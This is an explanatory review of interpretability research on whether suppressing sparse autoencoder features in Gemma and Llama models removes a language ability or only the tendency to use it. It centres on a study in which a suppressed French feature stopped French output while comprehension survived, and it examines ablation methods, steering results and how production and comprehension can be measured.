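# Does suppressing a sparse autoencoder feature stop a language model from producing something it still understands?

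## What a feature is, how it is suppressed, and what counts as producing and understanding

A language model that knows French can normally both answer questions about a French text and write French. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Google's open Gemma 3 models, reports that after the researchers suppressed one internal component specific to French, the model stopped producing French but still understood it. Given a French news item and a four-option question about it, the model should still pick the right answer, but if asked to continue the item, it should write in another language.

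The component is a *feature*. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often name. How much the French result means depends on exactly what the researchers removed, at which depth in the model and at which words, and on what they accepted as evidence of understanding.

### From text to features

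A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer also has attention heads, which copy information only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

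An SAE usually works on the residual stream at one layer. Let $x$ be the vector at one token, with $n$ numbers in it. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the SAE first encodes the vector and then decodes it:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Entry $i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which measures how strongly that feature is present on this token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Training keeps every direction at length one, so the size of a feature's contribution depends only on its activation. The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

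The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, and the decoder determines what the feature adds to the residual stream. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) call these the encoder view and the decoder view in *Llama Scope*. People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, but a feature that reliably detects French does not necessarily make the model write French.

"Sparse" means that only a few features are active at once. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and the training objective pushes in the same direction. For the Gemma collections the basic objective is

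$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 mostly aim for somewhere between 10 and 150 active features per token, out of dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million.

Training SAEs at this scale is expensive, so researchers outside the large companies mostly rely on open collections. *Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), took more than a fifth of the training compute of GPT-3. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000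 or 128,000 features each.

### What the SAE leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact, and the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, can greatly affect the model's predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of a small model, Pythia-70M, with its reconstruction, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity rescales the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so that 25 means roughly as much uncertainty as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that errors in the residual stream harm the model's performance more than errors of similar relative size in the output of a single sublayer. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the only channel between earlier and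 later layers, so an error there affects everything downstream.

Larger dictionaries reduce an SAE's error only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Gao and colleagues found the error falls with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant, so some error remains however large the dictionary is. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text and found that Gemma Scope's error was not just noise but still contained a good deal of linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have captured.

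Suppressing a feature removes what the SAE assigned to that feature and leaves the error and all the other features in place. If the error contains some of the model's information about a French sentence, later layers still receive it. The model could then still understand the sentence because the SAE failed to capture all of that information, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether understanding and writing use separate mechanisms.

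A feature's name may also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. In the simplest setting, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally pass as decent reconstruction, yet recovered almost none of the true features. One design found 3 of 3,200. A "French feature" from a real language model may well track something in that model, but good reconstruction alone doesn't establish that.

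### Three ways to suppress a feature

Nearly every form of suppression moves the vector along the feature's direction, and the forms differ in how far. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write the general edit as

$$x' = x + (\tau - a)\,d$$

where $a$ is the feature's current activation and $\tau$ is the value the experimenter wants instead. Because the edit adds a difference to the original vector and never swaps in the reconstruction, the model doesn't pay the perplexity cost described above.

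In a two-dimensional example, the vector is $x = (3, 4)$, the feature direction is $d = (1, 0)$ and the activation is $a = 2$. The vector has 3 units along the feature's direction, 1 more than the activation. The encoder's bias can cause this difference. For example, an encoder that takes the first number and subtracts 1 returns 2. (Cunningham and colleagues report that the bias in their SAEs was always negative in practice.) The extra unit can also belong to other features, since a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions must contain directions that overlap.

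Zero ablation sets $\tau = 0$ and subtracts the feature's own contribution, which gives $(3,4) - 2\,(1,0) = (1,4)$. Directional ablation removes everything along the direction, whatever the activation, so $x' = x - d\,(d^{\top}x) = (0,4)$. Negative clamping sets an active feature to a fixed negative value, so $\tau = -5$ gives $(3,4) - 7\,(1,0) = (-4,4)$. The last column of the table covers a second token, $(-2,4)$, on which the feature is off.

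| Suppression | Change to the vector | Result for (3, 4), feature at 2 | Result for (−2, 4), feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | subtract $a\,d$ | (1, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Directional ablation | subtract $(d^{\top}x)\,d$ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Negative clamping to −5 | add $(-5-a)\,d$ where $a > 0$ | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |

If the encoder runs again on any of the three edited versions of $(3,4)$, it returns zero, so by the SAE's measure the feature is equally off in all of them. But the later layers take the vector as input, not the SAE's code, and they can respond very differently to $(1,4)$ and $(-4,4)$. The edits also differ on the second token. Directional ablation changes even tokens on which the feature was inactive, and here it pushes the vector *up* along the feature's direction.

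Researchers choose among the three for different reasons. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with an image encoder, uses zero ablation because it has no strength setting to tune. Cunningham and colleagues lowered the vector only until the feature went inactive, which in the example again gives $(1,4)$. When they did this to a feature for apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the logit for a following "s", roughly as one would hope. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses directional ablation on features for French and other languages.

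The argument for clamping a feature to a negative value is that setting it to zero is sometimes not enough. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a feature for evolution and adaptation in a small Gemma model on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the right answer was A. With the feature set to 0, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99, and setting it to −5 changed little. The probability of A began to fall between −10 and −15, and at around −18 to −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest natural activation on that question set was 10.88, so changing the answer took a value nearly twice as large and negative, which the feature never is without intervention.

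*AbsTopK* (2025) gives the conventional reading, in which pushing a feature to a negative value suppresses the concept. Farrell and colleagues tested another possibility, that the edit detects the topic and then disrupts the model with a large foreign vector, without removing anything. They kept the original features as triggers but injected the directions of random features. This substantially reduced the effect on the targeted knowledge in one Gemma model but not in the other, where the particular direction may hardly have mattered.

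*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a common scale for such edits. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and measures an edit relative to the natural difference between the two. A dose of +1 leaves the model unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives the component the value it has on the partner prompt. Suppose a French feature has activation 2 on a French sentence and 0 on its English translation. Zero ablation is a dose of −1. Directional ablation, which in the example above has the same effect as setting the activation to −1, is a dose of −2. Clamping to −5 is a dose of −6.

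Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and attention heads, not SAE features, so applying their results to features is a guess. Still, the results suggest caution about both zero ablation and strong negative clamps. Across four models, 68 of 81 downstream components responded in proportion to the dose when it was between +1 and −1. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which normally oppose the edited component and oppose it less when its signal drops. The behaviour then partly survives, so a weak effect from zero ablation may understate a feature's role. Beyond −1, where strong negative clamps operate, the response was no longer proportional and levelled off.

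Strong edits can also damage a model's general abilities. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers added or subtracted 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at various strengths. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed fairly stable under moderate edits but fell sharply under stronger ones. A claim that suppression affected only French needs a similar check, which the French study ran using the general test MMLU.

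### Which layer and which tokens

An edit at layer 20 cannot change what layers 1 to 19 have already computed. By that depth, attention heads may have copied the gist of a French sentence to later positions, or earlier layers may have written it along other directions. Suppressing a French feature late in the model could then leave comprehension intact only because earlier layers had already extracted the meaning. An early edit may instead interfere with recognising the words. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) surveyed 3.9 million features in six models and found that features which respond to a single vocabulary item are concentrated in the first layers, up to about layer 4 in Gemma.

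The choice of layer affects the result. When Deng and colleagues repeated their ablation layer by layer, the rise in the model's loss on the targeted language varied widely with depth. There is no agreed best layer. For steering behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The release also offers the widest choice of SAEs at those layers, so convenience may partly explain their popularity.

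Token position matters even more for a claim about understanding. An experimenter can suppress the feature at every token, including the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates. Information in these models flows from earlier positions to later ones, so suppressing the feature only at generated tokens does not change how the model processes the prompt. In a multiple-choice test, the model computes the logits for its answer letter at the last token of the prompt, before it has generated anything. If the answer is a single letter and suppression starts with the first generated token, the comprehension score cannot change, whatever the feature does.

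Anthropic's researchers met the same issue when they steered the whole prompt, including the human's question. They listed this as a limitation because it may have altered how the model processed the input, and suggested steering only the response. That makes sense when the goal is to change only the output, but a test of whether comprehension survives should suppress the feature on every token of the French passage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues show an intermediate option, confining edits to a chosen span such as the question or the answer options.

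### Producing and understanding

The usual test of production is free generation. The experimenter gives the model a prompt that would normally lead to French, lets it write, and uses a classifier to identify the language of each output. The score is the share of outputs in French. Deng and colleagues used such a classifier to check whether a model had continued a text in the language they were steering it towards. The classifier doesn't measure the quality of the French, and a low score could mean either fluent English or gibberish, so someone still has to read the outputs.

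A test of comprehension must let the model show what it understood from a French text without writing any French. Multiple-choice reading questions do this because the answer is a letter, but raw accuracy overstates comprehension, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Farrell and colleagues used a model that answered 44% of 1,273 biology questions correctly, but they kept only the 172 questions (13.5% of the total) that it got right under all 24 orderings of the options. A well-informed model may also answer a reading question from general knowledge without using the passage.

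Accuracy can also stay flat while the model's scores for the answers change. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore tracked the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the right letter and the highest-scoring wrong one. Editing single features in the question or the options moved this margin up or down by 0.187 on average, but turned only about 0.2% of initially wrong answers into right ones. An "intact" comprehension score may therefore mean that the edit had no effect, or that its effect was too small to change the answer.

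Translating French into English requires a model to understand French and write English, while translating English into French requires it to write French. A model that can do the first but not the second hasn't lost the general ability to translate. Translating from French is also harder to do by guessing than answering multiple-choice questions.

A second, independent distinction is between *capability*, which is what a model can do given a fair chance and a clear request, and *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. A model that answers French questions in English but switches to good French when told to has lost the propensity to write French and kept the capability. To show that the capability is gone, an experimenter has to try hard to bring it out, with explicit instructions, worked examples, or a first sentence in French. The French study contrasts the model's ability to understand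 French with its propensity to generate it. That description would fit a model that could still write French but no longer tended to, as well as one that could not.

Capability here has to mean what the model can do while the suppression is running, because the model regains everything it lost once the suppression is switched off. Farrell and colleagues point out that their own method edits the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so the original knowledge is still in the model.

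When an intervention damages one ability but not another, researchers call the result a *dissociation*, a term from the study of patients with brain injuries. If suppressing a French feature severely impaired a model's French writing but left its French reading intact, that would be a single dissociation. However, the writing test may simply be easier to disrupt than the reading test. Suppose suppression lowers the chance that the model stays in French from 99.9% to 98% at each token, and that once it leaves French it doesn't return. Over 100 tokens, the chance of an all-French answer falls from about 90% to about 13%. An equally small disturbance could have little effect on the score of a reading test that requires only a one-letter answer.

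A *double* dissociation adds a second intervention with the reverse effect. For French, the second edit would leave the model able to write fluent French but unable to answer questions about a French passage. Even if the writing test is easier to fail, that could not explain both results, because the model would pass it after the second edit while failing the comprehension test.

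## Experiments that suppress the features of one language

Researchers had been finding, removing and amplifying language features for about a year before the French study. Most measured how well the model predicted text or which language it wrote in. Of the experiments in this section, only the French one suppressed a language's feature and then tested whether the model still understood that language.

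### The French feature in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, listed for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that people often describe SAE interventions as "removing capabilities" without checking whether the model has lost knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The researchers suppressed features of Gemma 3 that respond to a single language, then measured how well the model could produce, comprehend and translate that language. Suppressing one French feature suppressed French production but left French comprehension and the MMLU score intact. MMLU's questions are in English, so that score shows only that the edit did no general damage.

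The researchers conclude that a model's understanding of French and its tendency to generate French are "mechanistically decoupled", and that SAE interventions in general are shallow because they bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. The researchers also ask whether the same is true of interventions on neurons, and possibly of fine-tuning.

The abstract doesn't give any scores, the size of the Gemma 3 model, the layer, the kind of suppression or the tokens where it was applied. It mentions a translation test but doesn't give the result, which would be the most useful of these missing details because comparing translation from French with translation into French would test reading and writing separately.

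One French feature is also weak evidence about SAE interventions in general. A model that stops writing French can still express nearly everything it knows in English. It has no comparable alternative for facts about biology, so language may be the easiest place to find a feature whose suppression stops production but leaves understanding intact.

### Finding a language's features

Deng and colleagues ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences came from Flores-200, a collection of translations of English sentences into 200 languages. Since the content is the same in every language, a consistent difference in a feature's activation should reflect the language. For feature $s$ and language $L$, they computed a monolinguality score $\nu$:

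$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_L|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_L} f_s(x), \qquad \gamma_s^L = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I, \qquad \nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_L$ is the set of residual stream vectors from texts in language $L$, $f_s(x)$ is the activation of feature $s$ on vector $x$, and $K$ is the number of languages. The score is the feature's average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine. For most languages, the top feature scored far above the rest. For example, feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a high average activation on Chinese and a very low one on the other languages.

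The score does not reliably exclude features that two languages share. A feature that averages 9 on French, 9 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages gets a French score of 9 − 9/9 = 8, only slightly below the 9 it would get if it averaged 0 on Spanish too. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

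A stricter method comes from Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They call it SAE-LAPE and applied it mainly to Llama 3.2 1B, with 15 languages. Their SAEs read the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. For each feature, they took the share of tokens in each language that activate it, rescaled these shares to sum to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

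$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all 15 scores $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$. To be selected, a feature also had to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts, and no other language could reach half the top language's rate. Out of about two million features, 540 passed, an average of 36 per language.

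Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, identified each language's features using text in only that language. They kept the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences and discarded those that were also active in every one of 100 strings of random tokens, reasoning that these respond to things like punctuation and not to the language. This usually left fewer than five features per language in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In every non-English language they analysed, one of these features was much stronger than the others, which makes it more plausible that suppressing a single French feature could have a large effect.

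An experiment like the French one may not be possible for English. Wong and colleagues found few English features, and the strongest was barely active. They suggest that English-specific features are hard to isolate because the model's general concepts are entangled with English.

A feature that passes one of these filters can still represent more than which language is in use. Andrylie and colleagues found Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, a Thai feature for the word "Thailand" and a Portuguese one for "Brazil". Suppressing all the features specific to Korean could therefore remove some knowledge about Korea along with the language.

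*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the features of other languages weakly or lose them, so a direction that appears to represent French may not isolate it. Most of this work relies on the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained mainly on English text. Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training data as a limitation.

### What removing the features does to prediction

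Deng and colleagues applied directional ablation to the top two features of each language, one layer at a time, and measured the cross-entropy loss on texts in that language and in others. The loss rose much more in the targeted language than in the others. When they ablated French features in Gemma 2 2B, the loss on Japanese barely changed in any layer. The loss on Spanish rose noticeably in some layers, and they attribute this to features that French and Spanish share.

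Wong and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with features chosen by their own method and got the same selective pattern, with larger effects in later layers. Ablating the English features changed almost nothing. Because two different ways of choosing features gave the same result, it is unlikely to be an artifact of Deng's scoring formula.

Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's features in all layers at once by subtracting 20% of each feature's maximum activation along its direction at every token. Unlike zero ablation or clamping, this changes a token by the same amount whether or not the feature is active on it. Perplexity again rose mainly in the targeted language. Adding the same amount instead had little effect on the targeted language but could badly disrupt the others. One would expect this if these features shift the balance between languages, because pushing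 a model towards French would do little harm on French text but a lot on Thai text.

In some layers, ablating the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. Deng and colleagues call the features synergistic. One possible reason is that each feature partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

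The shape of the loss function could produce the same result without any backup. Suppose the next word is either a French word or an English one, and the French word's logit is 5 higher. The loss when the French word comes next is $\ln(1 + e^{-5})$, or about 0.01. If ablating either feature reduces the lead by 3, the loss rises to about 0.13. Ablating both reduces the lead by 6, which puts the English word ahead by 1 and raises the loss to about 1.31. The joint increase is more than five times the sum of the separate ones, although the two features' effects on the lead simply add. The loss on other languages would not jump this way, because the French features do not support the right answer there.

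The same arithmetic would explain how suppressing one feature could stop a model from writing French altogether. The suppression would only have to make French words score slightly lower than their competitors when the model picks the next word, which would not require destroying anything in the model.

### Why loss on French text does not test comprehension

Cross-entropy loss on a French text rises if the model no longer understands the text, but also if it still understands the text and predicts that the next word will be in English.

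Suppose the text begins "Le chat dort sur le" (the cat is sleeping on the), and suppression lowers the model's probability for "canapé" (couch) from 0.4 to 0.2. The loss at that word rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, regardless of which words gain the missing 0.2. If the English word "couch" gains it, the model still understands what the cat is sleeping on, but if words unrelated to cats or furniture gain it, the model has lost the meaning of the sentence.

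Deng and colleagues write both that language-specific features are crucial for controlling generation in the target language and that ablating them can lead to a loss of capabilities in that language. The experiment supports the claim about generation reasonably well. It is equally compatible with intact and damaged comprehension, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the French study.

### What the feature responds to

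A test with mixed-language sentences gives some evidence of what these features track. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. For example, an English sentence about a museum visit ended in "galería". They compared how strongly the features activated on the noun in the sentence and on the noun alone.

Putting Spanish text before a French or Korean noun made the Spanish feature more active on that noun, though less active than on Spanish nouns. It also made the feature for the noun's own language less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers and for French nouns than for Korean ones, perhaps because French is more similar to Spanish.

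The feature therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word itself. This fits a feature that helps the model keep writing in the current language better than one that looks up what a word means. A French noun means the same thing in a Spanish sentence as it does alone, but its French feature is weaker there. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the model still understood the nouns, so this is only a hint.

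Another of their tests comes closer to asking the model about its input. They gave it a text in one language, asked it to name the language, and tried to make it name a different one by adding a steering vector, the difference between the model's average internal activity on texts in the two languages. The plain version added the vector at every token. The improved version added it only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were both active.

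They scored the attempt by the model's loss on the wrong language's name, where a lower loss means the model found the wrong answer more likely. As they extended the edit from one layer to three consecutive layers, the switched version got better at misleading the model, while the plain version got worse. The switched version also did less damage to predictions in other languages.

The vector may have made the model mistake a French text for a Japanese one, which would mean it affected more than the model's writing. But the model answers by writing the name of a language, so a vector that pushes it towards Japanese may only make the word "Japanese" more likely. Naming a text's language is also a different task from following its content. The test does show that this kind of intervention can affect what a model reports about a text, which would be unexpected if reading and writing were strictly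 separate. However, the vector is a much broader edit than suppressing one feature, so the result isn't direct evidence against the French study.

The same technique made models continue a text in a different language. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, the switched version applied to three layers succeeded more often than the plain version applied to one layer. The switched version's success rates ranged from 72% to 97%.

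### Pushing a model into French

Steering a single feature can change the language a model writes in. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, and picked the features whose activation differed most. They then gave Gemma 2 models 500 English prompts and raised one feature in one layer by its average difference. Given the prompt "Artificial intelligence is important because", a model wrote "c'est le futur" (it's the future) and went on in fluent French.

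In the paper's abstract, the success rate is given as up to 90%. In the detailed results for Gemma 2 9B, it ranges from 85.2% for French to 97.8% for Chinese, measured with fastText, an automatic language classifier. Asking an instruction-tuned version of the model to write in French worked only 62.6% of the time. For Spanish and French, steering preserved the prompt's content best in layers 29 to 36 of 42 and had little effect in early layers.

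Chou and colleagues also looked for what activates these features. At layer 29, one attention head contributed far more than any other to the feature of each of the four languages when the input was in that language. In ordinary use, then, the feature that can make the model write French gets much of its activation from French text already in the input. They caution that this part of their analysis is correlational.

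Chou and colleagues showed that amplifying a single feature is often enough to make a model write French where it would have written English. They did not try suppressing the feature, which would test whether the model needs it to write French. They did use an automatic similarity score to compare the meaning of the steered outputs with that of the prompts, and the score for French was 0.395, against 0.477 for the prompted model. But the prompts were in English, so the score measures whether the output stayed on topic, not how well the model reads French.

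The French that steering produces is often poor. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and used a steered feature to set it instead. Averaged over the models and five languages, 92% of the outputs were in the intended language. For French, the rate was 92% in Gemma 2 2B, 86% in Gemma 2 9B and 99% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the French translations scored only 14 to 23 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while ordinary prompting scored 44 to 47. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly and then added meaningless text.

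Andrylie and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they amplified many features at once in a model given no prompt. Stronger steering produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent text. When the model wrote code, it put the comments and text strings in the target language and kept the programming syntax in English, which suggests that the features influence the choice of language where more than one language would work.

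### Which experiments tested understanding

Deng's study, Andrylie's study and the single-feature steering study measured loss or perplexity, the language of the output, the model's ability to name a language, or similarity to an English prompt. None of the three tested whether the model understood a text's content. Three other studies gave steered models questions to answer.

Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B passages and questions in English and tried to get answers in German, Spanish or Chinese by steering the model, prompting it to use the other language, or both. They used 100 questions per language, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

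| Answer language | Method | Answers in that language | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | steering | 38% | 71% |
| German | prompting | 36% | 75% |
| German | both | 84% | 71% |
| Spanish | steering | 80% | 55% |
| Spanish | prompting | 29% | 62% |
| Spanish | both | 95% | 67% |
| Chinese | steering | 82% | 58% |
| Chinese | prompting | 20% | 65% |
| Chinese | both | 96% | 57% |

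Among answers in the right language, steered answers scored 4 to 7 points lower than prompted ones. These differences are too small to mean much with so few answers; the prompted Chinese score, for instance, is based on only 20. Steering greatly changed the language of the answers but had fairly little effect on their correctness. This is a dissociation of a sort, but the passages were in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can still read a language when that language's feature is suppressed. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 and Llama, also with English passages.

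Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, tested how well a model understood a language when they strengthened that language's features. They gave Gemma 3 12B questions with content in one of 14 languages and strengthened three features of that language. The instructions were in English, and the model answered with a letter. Two of the three benchmarks included French. On XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy in French rose from 44.3% to 55.5%. On PAWS-X, where it must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy in French rose from 54.8% to 62.6%. Guessing would score 33% on XNLI and 50% on PAWS-X.

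Wang and Koehn point out that a change in the language of the response cannot explain these gains, since the answer is a letter. But the gains do not show that language features help with reading as well as writing either, so they do not count against the French study. Wang and Koehn applied the edit after the last layer and only at the last token of the prompt, when the model had already finished processing the text. It only had to rescale the vector, which does not change the order of the candidate answers, and convert it into logits.

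Since the edit adds the same vector for every question in a given language, it can only raise the scores of some letters relative to others by a fixed amount. A model that understood the questions but leaned towards answering "A" would have close to chance accuracy, and raising the score of "B" would correct that. In one of their control experiments, scaling up the model's own final vector, which cannot change the order of the letters, left accuracy at the baseline, which fits this explanation. They got gains of about the same size on a third benchmark, XCOPA, when they edited layer 6 instead. An edit at that layer could influence how the last token draws on the passage, so an effect on comprehension remains possible there.

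Their main result is still a reason for caution about the French study. If an edit that cannot affect reading can raise a multiple-choice score by 11 points, an unchanged score is weaker evidence about reading than it seems.

### Three explanations for spared comprehension

Suppose the French study's result is correct and the model did go on understanding French. At least three explanations would fit.

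The French feature may only make French words more likely in the output, and play no part in how the model works out what a text means. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a feature of this kind for translation. Removing it from Gemma 2 raised the share of outputs not in the requested language by up to 17.3 percentage points, and amplifying it lowered that share by up to 13.7. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that the feature controls whether the model starts translating and has little effect on which words it picks. Amplifying it made almost no difference to summarising or to finding names in a text. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern more weakly. If the French feature works like this, suppressing it should leave comprehension intact, whichever layer it is in.

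Alternatively, the feature may act after the model has understood the text. The model might rely heavily on French-specific activity in the early layers to read, and the suppression might come too late to interfere. If so, suppressing French features in an earlier layer, at every token of the passage, should lower the comprehension score. Wong and colleagues found larger effects in later layers, which is compatible with this explanation but fits a pure output bias equally well.

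A model may still understand French after one French feature is suppressed because other features carry the same information. Deng and colleagues found more than one French feature in Gemma 2, Andrylie and colleagues found dozens of features per language, and the SAE's reconstruction error may also contain information about the language. The remaining information could be enough for reading French but not for writing it. Writing requires a French word to score higher than the alternatives at every step, so it could fail as soon as the total signal weakens. If so, suppressing enough French features together should damage comprehension too, and the result with a single feature would not be evidence that reading and writing use separate mechanisms.

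## Can production and comprehension be measured separately?

A researcher who claims that a model still understands French but no longer writes it needs a separate score for each ability. Both scores come from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) argues in *Reading Without a Reader* that the usual scores therefore cannot isolate either ability.

After a brain injury, some people can still write but not read, and others have the reverse problem. Saldaña Ulloa tried to test whether language models can fail in both ways, using small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. None of the attempts produced a valid test, for reasons that also matter for experiments on suppressed features.

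### Writing the right word implies preferring it

Saldaña Ulloa began with two simple definitions. A model *produces* a word if it writes that word when always picking the most probable token. A model *comprehends* a word if it gives that word a higher probability than one wrong alternative.

Suppose the right word is "chien" (dog) and the rival is "chat" (cat). A model that writes "chien" has ranked it above every other token in its vocabulary, including "chat", so it also passes the comprehension test. The result "writes but cannot read" is therefore impossible by definition, whatever happens inside the model.

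A model can easily pass the comprehension test but fail the production test, because "chien" has to rank above only one other word for comprehension and above tens of thousands for production. For example, a model that ranks "chien" second, just behind the English word "dog", fails only the production test. These definitions therefore allow comprehension without production, which the French study reports, but not the reverse.

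The proof covers only single-token words. With longer words, a model can write one word while giving its rival a higher total probability. For example, the right word's first token might have probability 0.4 and its second 0.5, for a total of 0.20, while the rival's tokens have 0.35 and 0.9, for a total of about 0.32. The model starts the right word because 0.4 is higher than 0.35, so it never reaches the rival's more probable ending. But a fair comparison also needs two words with the same number of tokens. In a pool of 50 items built for the purpose, only one met both conditions in GPT-2 and Pythia.

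### Two scores with a term in common

The next design resembled a suppression experiment. Saldaña Ulloa disabled one attention head or one sublayer at a time and measured the damage to each ability on a continuous scale. Let $a$ be the log-probability of the right word, $b$ that of the rival and $c$ that of the model's top choice, each averaged over the tokens. The scores were

$$\text{comprehension} = a - b, \qquad \text{production} = a - c$$

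The production score is zero when the right word is the model's top choice and negative otherwise.

In all three models tested, lesions that did more damage to comprehension also tended to do more damage to production, even among lesions of similar overall severity (rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48). Both scores contain $a$, so any lesion that makes the right word less probable lowers both, even if it has no other effect. The correlations therefore don't establish that one mechanism serves both abilities.

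Changes in $a$ alone explained 96% of the variance in production damage and 57% of that in comprehension damage. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term, the correlation between the two kinds of damage fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

### No common scale for damage

To say that a lesion harms production more than comprehension, a researcher has to measure both kinds of damage on the same scale. This is difficult when most lesions do almost nothing and a few cause severe damage. In GPT-2, the largest production damage was more than 100 times the median.

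Suppose three lesions lower the comprehension score by 1, 2 and 3 units and the production score by 1, 2 and 300. The third lesion may have broken the model, even though the difference between its scores makes it look highly selective for production. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of rescaling the scores before subtracting one from the other. All three resulting indices still mostly measured overall damage to the model, with absolute correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

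Replacing each amount of damage with its rank among all the lesions solved this problem, because the rank difference no longer depended on the size of the lesion (the correlation was 0.01). But the rank difference can never exceed 1, and with several hundred lesions, the largest difference expected by chance was already 0.96, so no single lesion could stand out.

This objection applies to claims that an edit hurts one ability *more* than the other. If comprehension didn't change at all, we wouldn't need a common scale, because zero damage is zero on any scale. In practice, "intact" means that any change was too small for the test to detect, so the number of questions and the margin of error matter a lot.

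### How far the argument reaches

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that comprehension and production fail together, along with the statistics behind it and an attempt to link them to the model's weights. Saldaña Ulloa also withdrew a comparison with encoder–decoder models, which have separate networks for input and output. The comparison measured how differently the two networks represent the same text, but shuffling the words in each sentence barely changed the result, so the measure did not depend on what the sentences meant.

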